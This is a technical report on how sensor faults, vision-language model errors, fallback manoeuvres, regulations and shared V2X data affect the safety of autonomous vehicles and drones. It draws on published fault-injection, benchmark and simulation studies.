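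That 3% doesn't include the error added by the special training itself. The published scores imply that this model's error on clean data was about 27% higher than that of the same network without the training. Even so, when a sensor is faulty, this model with a perfect monitor would do better than the ordinary network with no monitor. The benchmark doesn't test how much of this benefit would remain with a monitor that misses faults or raises false alarms.

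### Language models that answer without seeing the road

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Developers are testing them in self-driving cars, where they could explain a scene or help choose a manoeuvre. Such a model could in principle also report that its camera is blinded, but in tests many models answer the question without mentioning the problem.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used the DriveBench test to compare 12 models on normal images, images damaged in one of 15 ways, and completely black images. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with normal images and 59.5% with black ones. Random guessing would score about 33%. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which can be enough to guess the most likely movement.

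Not every model behaved this way. The larger Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5% with black images, so it had clearly been using the original ones. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% in both cases, and with damaged images it kept answering "going ahead".

Xie and colleagues also found that the models seldom mentioned damage to an image unless the question mentioned it. When the question did, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. Some models then replied that they couldn't tell from the image, which the scoring counts as wrong even though it would often be the safest answer in a car.

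Newer tests have found similar problems. For *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added fog, rain or snow to clear road scenes and asked six small open models the same yes-or-no questions about each version. On average, the models changed only 29% of their answers. Some answers should stay the same, since fog doesn't change whether a junction has traffic lights, so this figure alone doesn't show how many were wrong. When the researchers used a blank image instead and asked for reasons, the models sometimes refused to answer but often gave confident driving advice.

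A planner could still use a model that is often wrong if the model's confidence fell when its answers became less reliable. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. On one set of questions, simulated glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was consistently overconfident, as gaps this large suggest, its average confidence rose from about 92% with clean images to 93% with glare.

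They also tested an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. Under glare, the score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell from 67 to 60 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65 to 52 for LLaVA-OneVision, on a scale where 50 is chance. But for NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, the score worked slightly better with glare than without.

Training can teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks evidence. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked each question twice, once with all the images needed to answer it and once with some of them withheld. To succeed, a model had to answer correctly the first time, decline the second time and mark the relevant objects in the images. The best model without special training answered 67% of the questions correctly when it had enough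 evidence, but met all the requirements on only 22% of the pairs. After training on such pairs, Gemma-4-12B reached 63%. The images were undamaged, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would also decline when the sun blinds its camera.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the models in these tests are small, partly because a car needs quick answers from limited hardware. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

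### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because faults are rare. Suppose a sensor is faulty in one check out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. A million checks would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faulty | 99 | 1 |
| Sensor working | 9,999 | 989,901 |

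Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, which is too often for a car to brake each time.

This also affects how to read test results. In the Apollo simulations, 85% of the reported faults were real, but Antonante and colleagues had designed the scenarios to provoke faults. Their scores appear to imply that about 7% of possible output errors were present at any moment, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. If errors were a hundred times rarer and the monitor worked equally well, only about 5% of its reports would be real.

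With a higher threshold, the test raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. In the GNSS example, allowing one false alarm in a million checks instead of one in a hundred raises the threshold from 6.63 to 23.9. The test then flags only residuals above 10.9 metres, and its chance of catching a 6-metre fault in a single reading drops from 54% to about 1%.

The monitor could instead wait for three alarms in a row. If the noise in each check is independent, this also cuts false alarms to about one in a million, but it delays the response and misses brief faults.

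Another option is to raise an alarm only when two different monitors both detect a fault. The monitors could compare data from other vehicles as well as from the car's own sensors. If each has the error rates in the table and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 98 of the 100 faults and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. But a harmless event that sets off both monitors, such as a hard bump in the road, would still cause a false alarm.

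## When does a bad input become an accident, and what fallback prevents it?

Most input errors cause an accident only if they last long enough, and affect something close enough to the car's path, to change how it drives. Later stages of the software correct many errors without any alarm, so the car rarely needs to brake for a suspected fault. Braking for every one would be dangerous for the vehicles behind it.

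### From one bad frame to a bad plan

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses the car ahead in one of them. The tracking software keeps tracking the car by predicting its new position from its last known position and speed. If the car has just begun to brake at 6 m/s², the prediction is off by only 3 centimetres after a tenth of a second, but by 3 metres after one second without a detection and 12 metres after two. Trackers usually drop an object after a set number of missed frames, and the planner may then treat its place as empty road.

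Many trackers also filter out brief false objects by confirming a new object only after several detections in a row. But waiting for a third detection takes 0.2 seconds, so a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres before it can react to a real pedestrian.

A consistently wrong position is harder to filter out. If a tilted sensor shifts an object a metre to the left in every frame, the positions are consistent and the tracker accepts them. A growing error can do more damage because the prediction software projects it forward. If a parked car appears to move 10 centimetres towards the lane in each frame, at 10 frames per second, the software calculates a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. It may then predict that the car will move 3 metres in the next three seconds and block the lane.

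*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and maps the conditions under which one error causes the next. Accidental errors pass through the same software, so many of these conditions apply to them too.

| Error | Likely result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A real object is missing for many frames | collision | the object is close to the car's path |
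| A false object persists for many frames | hard braking | the object appears close ahead |
| The car's estimated position drifts | the car leaves its lane or the road | the faulty sensor dominates the position estimate |
| The software detects an object late | collision, or nothing | how fast the two are approaching each other |
| The software mispredicts another car's movement | needless braking or collision | the traffic scene, such as an apparent merge |
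| The software misreads a traffic sign | the car breaks a rule | which sign it is, and whether the map already includes it |

Late detections, wrong predictions and misread signs therefore cause harm only in particular traffic scenes. Whether they do also depends on the software's design. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and may skip the prediction for very slow ones, so the creeping parked car might have no effect on it. Many of the attack studies also tested simpler systems than a real car would use. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 detection or localisation attacks on systems with sensor fusion.

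### What a detector's score leaves out

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 180 frames out of 200. Its recall is 90% however the 20 misses are distributed. A tracker can bridge them all if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the detector misses the pedestrian for two seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises mAP for treating all errors equally and proposes scoring each by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a different safety score, based on the boxes that detectors draw around objects, and checks it against collision rates in simulated driving.

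Standard detection scores such as mean average precision (mAP) are still useful for comparing detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that mAP correlated strongly with how well a simulated car drove. A score based on the planner's output correlated less strongly, at 0.78 with driving quality and 0.77 with the number of collisions. The experiments used only one planner. A car whose detector has a higher mAP will probably crash less on average, but mAP doesn't show whether a particular fault will cause a crash.

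To find that out, researchers use closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what its sensors detect next.

### Injecting faults into a moving car

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, ran an early test of this kind on openpilot, driver-assistance software that follows the car ahead and keeps to its lane. In 5,640 simulations, they timed the faults for risky moments, such as when the car was closing in on the one ahead. The faults took effect in 3,678 runs and led to a hazard in 36% of those. A hazard could be an unsafe gap, a needless stop or a lane departure, not necessarily a crash. In 31% of the hazardous runs, openpilot gave no alert.

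This version of openpilot estimated the distance to the car ahead from radar and camera data, but relied mainly on the radar. Wrong camera distances caused no hazards, and when the radar was wrong, correct camera distances didn't prevent collisions.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo with a method called FADE. They ran each fault in 100 simulated scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. A search algorithm adjusted the fault's settings to make the driving as dangerous as possible. They also ran each scenario without the fault, to exclude violations that would have happened anyway. The table gives the average number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the fault caused violations.

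| Fault | In the camera | In the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Least harmful fault tested | 0.2 (mist on the lens) | 51 (line fault, a form of ageing) |
| Most harmful fault tested | 34.2 (broken lens) | 95 (sensor tilted) |

Apollo uses LiDAR directly to locate and avoid obstacles, so a tilted LiDAR did much more harm than a tilted camera. Some camera faults mattered only in specific situations, such as at traffic lights. A reddish colour cast made Apollo mistake green lights for red and stop, while a yellowish cast made it drive through yellow lights.

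These numbers are not crash rates, because the search looked for harmful settings and "violation" also covers speeding, running a red light, blocking another road user and failing to arrive. Stopping safely after noticing a tilted LiDAR would still count as a violation. Tian and colleagues also tried to recreate some of the failures on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% to 92% of them happened again, depending on the fault. This suggests that the simulated failures were fairly realistic, but it doesn't show how often they would occur on the road.

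In *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, Matos (2025) counted safe stops separately. He tested Autoware, another open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In each fault, a sensor either stopped sending data or produced severe noise. The fault began at one of five points on a city route and lasted until the end of the run.

| Sensor | No data (5 runs each) | Severe noise (5 runs each) |
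|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 5 collisions | 5 failures to arrive, without a collision |
| Gyroscope | all completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 failure to arrive |
| Accelerometer, orientation data, GNSS | all completed | all completed |

In 25 further runs with a noisy gyroscope, the car collided 15 times, left its lane or route 6 times and failed to arrive 4 times.

Losing all LiDAR data is one of the easiest faults to detect, yet Autoware kept driving until it hit something. A simple timer that stopped the car when data no longer arrived would probably have prevented most of those collisions. GNSS errors of about 20 metres had no effect because Autoware located itself mainly by matching LiDAR data to a map. Matos cautions that GNSS could matter more on an open motorway, where there is less to match. He also left out the camera because Autoware's traffic-light recognition did not work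 in this set-up.

In all three systems, the most damaging faults tended to affect the sensors the software relied on most. The ranking of LiDAR above cameras therefore wouldn't apply to a car that drives using only cameras.

### False perceptions at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026, first posted in 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues bypassed the sensors and altered the information that perception passes to the driving software. A simulated car had to find a gap in a stream of five vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. The researchers ran the simulation 8,695 times with only ordinary sensor errors and 9,661 times with false perceptions enabled.

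Hiding a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and hiding part of the view multiplied them by 4.9. The multiplier was 2.5 for rotating the positions of vehicles, 2.2 for adding a phantom vehicle and 1.8 for delaying the information. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At 54 km/h, the crossing vehicles' top speed, a vehicle travels about 4 metres during the shorter delay and 9 metres during the longer one.

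The effect of a fault depended heavily on the traffic scene. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by about 6, but doing so with the third cut them by three quarters. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Results from one junction are therefore a poor basis for ranking faults in general.

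Faults labelled "permanent" multiplied the odds of a crash by 3.9, and intermittent ones by 2.3. The 3.9 figure understates the danger of a permanent fault because the software either activated the fault or left it off at random at the start of each run. The chance of activation ranged from 1% to 50%, so only about 18% of the "permanent" runs contained a fault. The crash rates calculated from the published figures are about 1.3% for normal runs and roughly 20% for runs with an active permanent fault.

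The paper also reports that false perceptions reduced the smallest gap between vehicles by an average of 1.6 metres, from 8.6 metres. This result is doubtful. In the "permanent" group the average reduction was 1.73 metres, although about four-fifths of its runs contained no fault. To produce that average, the gap in the runs with a fault would have to shrink by more than 9 metres, which is more than the original gap. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other way, which could also have affected the collision figures.

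### Fallbacks that keep the car moving

The mildest response is to ignore a faulty sensor or give it less weight. This works if another sensor can do the same job, as when Autoware lost GNSS. It would have helped less with Apollo's tilted LiDAR, because the cameras could not fully replace the LiDAR. This approach also fails when one cause affects both sensors. Tian and colleagues found far more violations when strong light hit the camera and the LiDAR together.

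If the remaining sensors have a shorter range, the car can slow down. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, slowing from 30 to 15 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 73 to 21 metres. Slowing down works well in fog but poorly when the car's estimate of its position is false, since a slower car can still steer into the wrong lane.

A stricter response is to limit where and when the car drives. The roads, speeds and weather that a system is designed to handle make up its operational design domain. An operator could keep cars off motorways in dense fog. This restriction works well for conditions that can be forecast, but it doesn't help when a stone cracks a lens halfway through a journey. If the car can no longer drive safely anywhere nearby, either a human must take over or the car must stop itself.

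### How long does a driver need?

A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres during a two-second warning. Rubaiyat and colleagues cite an average reaction time of about 1.8 seconds for drivers who get a visual warning. By then the car has travelled 54 of those metres, and it needs another 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s².

| Delay before braking | Distance covered in that time | Total distance to stop |
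|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (automatic braking) | 9 m | 73 m |
| 1.8 s (driver responding to a visual warning) | 54 m | 118 m |
| 2.7 s (average takeover in experiments) | 81 m | 145 m |
| 10 s | 300 m | 364 m |

The 2.7-second figure comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. A system designed around the average would therefore leave many drivers too little time.

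Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

In the openpilot test, the average time between alert and hazard ranged from 2.7 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that drivers generally have enough time to react. That seems optimistic for the shortest average, because a driver who takes 1.8 seconds to react has only 0.9 seconds left. Braking hard for that long would slow a car from 60 to about 46 mph. The driver might have a little longer, since an unsafe gap isn't yet a collision, but the test had no human drivers. When openpilot lost its radar or camera data, it alerted the driver and switched itself off without slowing down.

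A warning can also come too late to help, as in some of the Tesla crashes described earlier. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 7.5 seconds to stop. So it travels more than 400 metres after the warning, and its remaining sensors have to be good enough to keep it safe over that distance.

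### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel, so when it cannot safely continue, it must be able to bring itself to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. It might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive to the next exit. The safer places usually take longer to reach, so the taxi must drive further with a fault.

When fog disables a car's sensors on a motorway, stopping in the lane can cause a crash because the fog also hides the car from the traffic behind it. If visibility is 50 metres, a driver approaching at 30 metres per second would see the stopped car only 50 metres ahead but would need 118 metres to stop, assuming a 1.8-second reaction time.

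Moving to a safer place can be more dangerous than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked and hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise's recall notice, its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. That error both triggered the fallback and led the software to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

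A fallback that works for one car can also fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said its cars can treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut caused a surge in these requests.

### Why a drone can't simply stop

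A car with a broken gyroscope can usually still brake to a halt, but a multirotor drone needs its gyroscopes to stay level. Cutting the motors would make the drone fall almost 5 metres in the first second. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that the low-level controllers in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, run at rates such as 400 times a second.

Drones therefore depend heavily on spare motion sensors. Flight controllers such as the Pixhawk series contain several IMUs that resonate at different frequencies, so one vibration is less likely to corrupt them all. PX4 can run several position and motion estimators at once, each using a different IMU or compass, and switch to another if the current one becomes inconsistent with its measurements.

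ArduPilot, another common autopilot, scores the mismatch between the sensor data and its estimates of position, velocity and compass direction. If at least two of these scores stay above a threshold for about a second, the autopilot first tries another estimator. If that fails and the flight mode depends on position, a multirotor lands by default. A slow GNSS drift may not trigger this response because it can leave only small mismatches (see the previous section).

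Landing without a known position also carries risks. A drone that descends 30 metres at 1 metre per second in a 5-metre-per-second wind could drift up to 150 metres. Returning home, a common response to a lost radio link, is unsuitable here because the drone needs its position to find the way. A fixed-wing drone has even fewer options because it must keep moving to stay in the air.

### What the rules require

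On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. New UN vehicle regulations generally take effect only after countries have had six months to object, so this one will probably take effect in early 2027. The United States isn't part of the treaty under which countries apply these regulations.

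The rules described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service.

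UL 4600, a voluntary US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, also centres on a safety case. Developers are expected to explain how their system handles faults, but the standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or set a pass mark for fallbacks. A developer could therefore justify stopping in the lane on a quiet street but would need a different argument for a motorway.

The UN documents now use the term "mitigated risk condition". A draft amendment to a parallel global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables. The new term is more accurate because stopping reduces the risk but may not minimise it.

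In April 2026, the engineering association SAE pointed out a gap in the draft's reporting rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026) explains that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach this condition when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Under that wording, stopping just beyond a blind bend could count as a successful fallback. Negotiators amended the fallback requirements before adopting the regulation in June.

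## What errors arise when honest vehicles share what they see?

In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data by radio, so a car can learn about a child behind a parked van from another car that can see her. Even if every sender is honest, the data can give the wrong position for her, arrive late or not arrive at all.

Sharing detections can help a car detect many more of the vehicles around it. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated a four-lane motorway on which half of the vehicles shared their detections. A car using only its own sensors detected about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked its view of the rest. With error-free sharing it detected about 98%, and no sharing vehicle could see the remaining 2%.

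### Points, features or finished detections

A vehicle can share its data before, during or after detection. If it sends raw LiDAR points (early fusion), the receiver adds them to its own point cloud and runs its detector on the result. Two cars that each have three LiDAR points on a distant cyclist might both miss him, but the six points combined may be enough to detect him.

If the vehicle sends neural features (intermediate fusion), the receiver combines them with its own on a bird's-eye-view grid, much as a single car combines camera and LiDAR features. If it sends finished detections (late fusion), the message is a list of boxes with positions, sizes, classes and confidence scores. The receiver merges boxes that seem to show the same object.

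*LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the message sizes below for two sets of real recordings, DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real. The data rates assume ten messages a second. The weaknesses come partly from a comparison in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| What the vehicle sends | Message size | Data rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
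| Raw LiDAR points | 1–2.4 MB | 80–190 Mbit/s | very sensitive to delay and position errors |
| Neural features, uncompressed | 8 MB | 640 Mbit/s | sender and receiver need compatible networks |
| Neural features, compressed | 128 KB | 10 Mbit/s | the same, and each lost piece matters more |
| Finished detections | up to 5.4 KB | up to 0.4 Mbit/s | the receiver can't recover what the sender missed |

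Uncompressed features take up more space than the raw points because the grid stores numbers for every cell, including empty road.

In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted three cars and a roadside unit with commercial radios and recorded how much data the links carried. *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.7 Mbit/s per link while all four were broadcasting. Of the messages in the table, only finished detections would fit within that rate.

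In Wang and colleagues' tests on V2X-Real, a car working alone had an average precision of 52.3. Sharing only short lists of boxes, about 0.2 KB per frame, raised this to 64.0, close to the 66.2 scored by the best method they tested. Sharing features helped more when the test required precise positions. On that stricter score, the box lists reached 47.3 and a method that shared only features reached 53.0.

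### Position and heading errors

A sender reports where objects are relative to itself, so the receiver needs the sender's position and heading to place them. An error in the sender's position shifts every object by the same distance. A heading error, like a misaligned sensor, shifts distant objects more. If the heading is wrong by 1°, an object 50 metres from the sender appears 0.87 metres out of place.

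Most tests count a detection as correct only if the detected box and the true box overlap by at least 50%, meaning that the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. If a box of width w shifts sideways by s, then:

overlap = (w − s) / (w + s)

For a car 2 metres wide, a shift of 0.87 metres leaves an overlap of 1.13/2.87, or 39%, so the test counts the car as missed. The largest shift that still passes is a third of the object's width, which is 67 centimetres for this car but only 17 centimetres for a pedestrian half a metre wide.

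Cars that share data can detect vehicles less accurately than a car alone, even when every message arrives. The cars that recorded V2X-Real relied on their own positioning, so the results include positioning errors. F-Cooper, an older method that shares features, scored 55.5 at the 50% overlap threshold, slightly above the single car's 52.3. At the 70% threshold it scored 36.9, below the single car's 42.4. F-Cooper therefore found more vehicles but placed them less accurately. The other methods that Wang and colleagues tested on V2X-Real beat the single car at both thresholds, so F-Cooper's way of combining features probably also contributed to its low score at 70%.

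Sharing errors may affect the detection of pedestrians more than that of cars. On V2X-Real, Yang and colleagues' own method raised the detection score for vehicles from 17.2 to 73.9 but lowered it for pedestrians from 30.9 to 17.4. When 30% overlap was enough to count as a detection, the pedestrian score hardly changed (36.4 without sharing, 36.0 with it), which suggests that the method still found the pedestrians but misplaced them. The scores without sharing may be unreliable, though, since the 17.2 for vehicles is far below the 52.3 that Wang and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

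A misplaced object can also appear twice. If the car's own sensors and a neighbour's message give positions 5 metres apart for the same lorry, the software may register two lorries. In the motorway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, a typical satellite-navigation error of 2 metres added about one such ghost to every 50-metre stretch, or about four when the sensors were also very noisy. *Fusion or Confusion?*, an earlier study by the same group (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), found a few ghosts even with accurate data, because the software sometimes failed to match two correct reports of the same vehicle. Position errors also grew as more vehicles shared data.

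Receivers can reduce these errors by lining up the objects that both vehicles see. Wang and colleagues' method, JigsawComm, does this with its shared maps. When they added random position and heading errors of up to 1 metre and 1°, it scored 65.7 on V2X-Real, compared with 66.2 without them. On an empty road, receivers would have few objects to line up.

### Late messages

A message describes where objects were when the sender measured them. A 4.5-metre-long car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. Its old and new positions then share 3 of the 6 metres they cover together, an overlap of 50%. After 200 milliseconds, the overlap is 20%.

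If the message includes the time of measurement and the object's speed, the receiver can calculate where the object is now. This is easier with finished detections, which can include a speed, than with raw points. The calculation also requires the two vehicles' clocks to agree. Wu and colleagues note that three earlier real-world datasets, including DAIR-V2X, have timing errors of 30 to 50 milliseconds between sender and receiver. An object moving at 15 metres per second travels up to 0.75 metres in that time. *CoST* (2025) reports that late messages considerably reduced accuracy on V2V4Real, one of the three datasets, whether vehicles shared raw points or finished detections.

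Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, measured how such errors affect driving. They simulated a car that received data from roadside units, and either delayed the data by 0.5 to 1 second or added position errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis and heading errors of up to 0.6°. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations.

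| What the car receives | No added error | Delay | Position and heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (driving alone) | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Raw points | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Features (F-Cooper) | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Finished detections | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

V2X-ViT had the best score without added errors but did worse than a car driving alone when its data arrived late. Under position errors, only V2X-ViT and sharing finished detections still scored higher than the single car. In one run, a position error made the car misjudge where a hidden pedestrian was, and it did not slow down in time and hit her.

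The test was small. The published collision rates are consistent with a test of 19 routes, which would mean the car crashed on seven when driving alone and on eight when using V2X-ViT with delayed data. The results show that sharing can do harm, but they are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

### Lost messages

Large messages are more likely to arrive late or not at all. Wang and colleagues tested several methods over the radio links recorded in CooperScene and over a constant 1.6 Mbit/s link. The table gives average precision at 50% overlap.

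| Method | Data per vehicle per frame | Everything arrives | 1.6 Mbit/s link | Recorded links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| V2X-ViT | 4,506 KB | 70.7 | 41.0 | 45.0 |
| CoBEVFlow | 171 KB | 72.7 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| InfoCom | 7.2 KB | 58.3 | 58.3 | 55.2 |
| JigsawComm | 2.07 KB | 79.8 | 79.8 | 74.5 |

At 1.6 Mbit/s, one V2X-ViT message would take more than 22 seconds to send, so the method did no better than a car alone. CoBEVFlow lost only 6 points even though its messages arrived about 0.9 seconds late, because it estimates how objects are moving and shifts the old features forward. JigsawComm sends less data by having each vehicle announce which grid cells it sees best. At most two vehicles send the features for any one cell, and each also sends a short list of boxes.

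A message can also arrive with pieces missing, and a network trained only on complete messages may misread the gaps. Yang and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the shared features on DAIR-V2X, which pairs a car with a roadside unit. Their method, LR-V2X, fell from 76.2 to 66.9 mAP but stayed above the 59.3 that a car scored without sharing. GenComm, another method that reconstructs features, scored only 43.2. Yang and colleagues rebuilt part of GenComm for this test, so the original might do better.

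LR-V2X fills in missing data using the pieces that arrived and the receiving car's own view. In one test, adding the car's own view raised the score by nearly 12 points. But the car can't see behind a parked van, where it most needs the missing data.

Reports from several vehicles can make up for an unreliable link. In the motorway simulation, only about 35% of messages got through at a distance of 500 metres, but the share of vehicles detected fell by about 8%, because an average of 3.4 vehicles reported each one.

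### Mismatched detectors and failing sensors

Neural features are useful only to a network that can decode them. Two separately trained networks may use the same entry in a feature list for different patterns, so manufacturers would have to agree on a format or translate between formats. Sharing finished detections avoids this problem, but one detector's 80% confidence may be no more reliable than another's 60%.

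Mixing cameras and LiDAR also reduces accuracy. On simulated recordings, Guo and colleagues compared groups in which every vehicle had LiDAR with groups in which some had only cameras. Average precision fell from 87 to 68 for F-Cooper, from 96 to 87 when vehicles shared finished detections, and from 96 to 89 for V2X-ViT.

A neighbouring vehicle may also have a sensor that is failing undetected. Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* that a majority vote among vehicles is not necessarily more reliable when some see better than others. Suppose a nearby car is right about a pedestrian 95% of the time, and two distant cars are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 82% of the time, so it would be better to trust the nearby car. Saidi and colleagues propose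 that a vehicle should change its conclusion only when a chosen group of better-placed vehicles all contradict it.

Disagreement between sensors doesn't prove that one is faulty. Liu and colleagues point out that working sensors can disagree about an object because they see it from different sides. These disagreements also make it harder to recognise a vehicle that sends deliberately false information, a problem the next section covers.

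### When an observation comes back as new evidence

Suppose car A estimates a pedestrian's position with a variance of 4 square metres, which is a typical error of 2 metres. A tells B, B tells C, and C tells A. Nobody else has seen her, so A has learned nothing new. But if A treats C's report as independent, it combines the two variances like this:

1/P = 1/4 + 1/4

The calculated variance P falls to 2. If the same report comes back three times, P falls to 1, although the real typical error is still 2 metres. Engineers call this double counting.

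If the variance of the car's estimate is too small, the software can reject correct data. Suppose a new sensor reading, with a variance of 1, is 4 metres from the estimate. With the estimate's correct variance of 4, the residual test described earlier gives 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, which is below the threshold of 6.63, so the software accepts the reading. With a false variance of 1, the test gives 4²/(1 + 1) = 8, so the software discards it.

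Vehicles could avoid the loop by sending only what their own sensors detect, or by labelling each observation with its origin. *Distributed Complementary Fusion for Connected Vehicles* (2022) proposes another way to prevent double counting. But Mohammadisarab and colleagues note that the sender may have already combined estimates from several sources, which the receiver then can't separate.

Covariance intersection works without knowing where the estimates came from. For two estimates a and b with covariance matrices A and B, it calculates:

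P⁻¹ = ω·A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)·B⁻¹

x = P·(ω·A⁻¹·a + (1 − ω)·B⁻¹·b)

Here x is the combined estimate and P is its covariance. The software picks the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes P as small as possible. If an estimate with a variance of 4 comes back and is combined with itself, then 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4 for any ω, so the variance stays at 4. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) points out that the method is immune to duplicated information.

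The method still benefits from two different views. Suppose car A measures a pedestrian's east–west position with a variance of 1 and her north–south position with a variance of 9, and car B's variances are the reverse. With ω = 0.5, the combined variance in each direction is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/9) = 1.8. If A puts her 10 metres east of a junction and B puts her 11 metres east, the combined estimate is 10.1 metres.

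Covariance intersection can be overcautious. If the two measurements really were independent, the ordinary formula would correctly give a variance of 0.9, half of what covariance intersection gives. A planner that relies on the method may therefore leave a wider gap than necessary. For a single quantity, such as distance along a lane, it keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other.

Covariance intersection also assumes that each sender states its own uncertainty correctly. It can't prevent ghosts, because the software decides which reports belong to the same object before using this method to combine them. Both motorway studies used it and still produced ghosts.

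### How risky is it to trust a neighbour?

*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh et al., 2025) estimates how often a car would make a wrong decision because of a neighbour's faulty data. In the paper's system, each car compares the data it receives with what its own sensors detect and reports matches and contradictions to a central authority. The authority withdraws a car's trusted status if its reputation falls too low, and bans it if contradictions recur in separate time windows.

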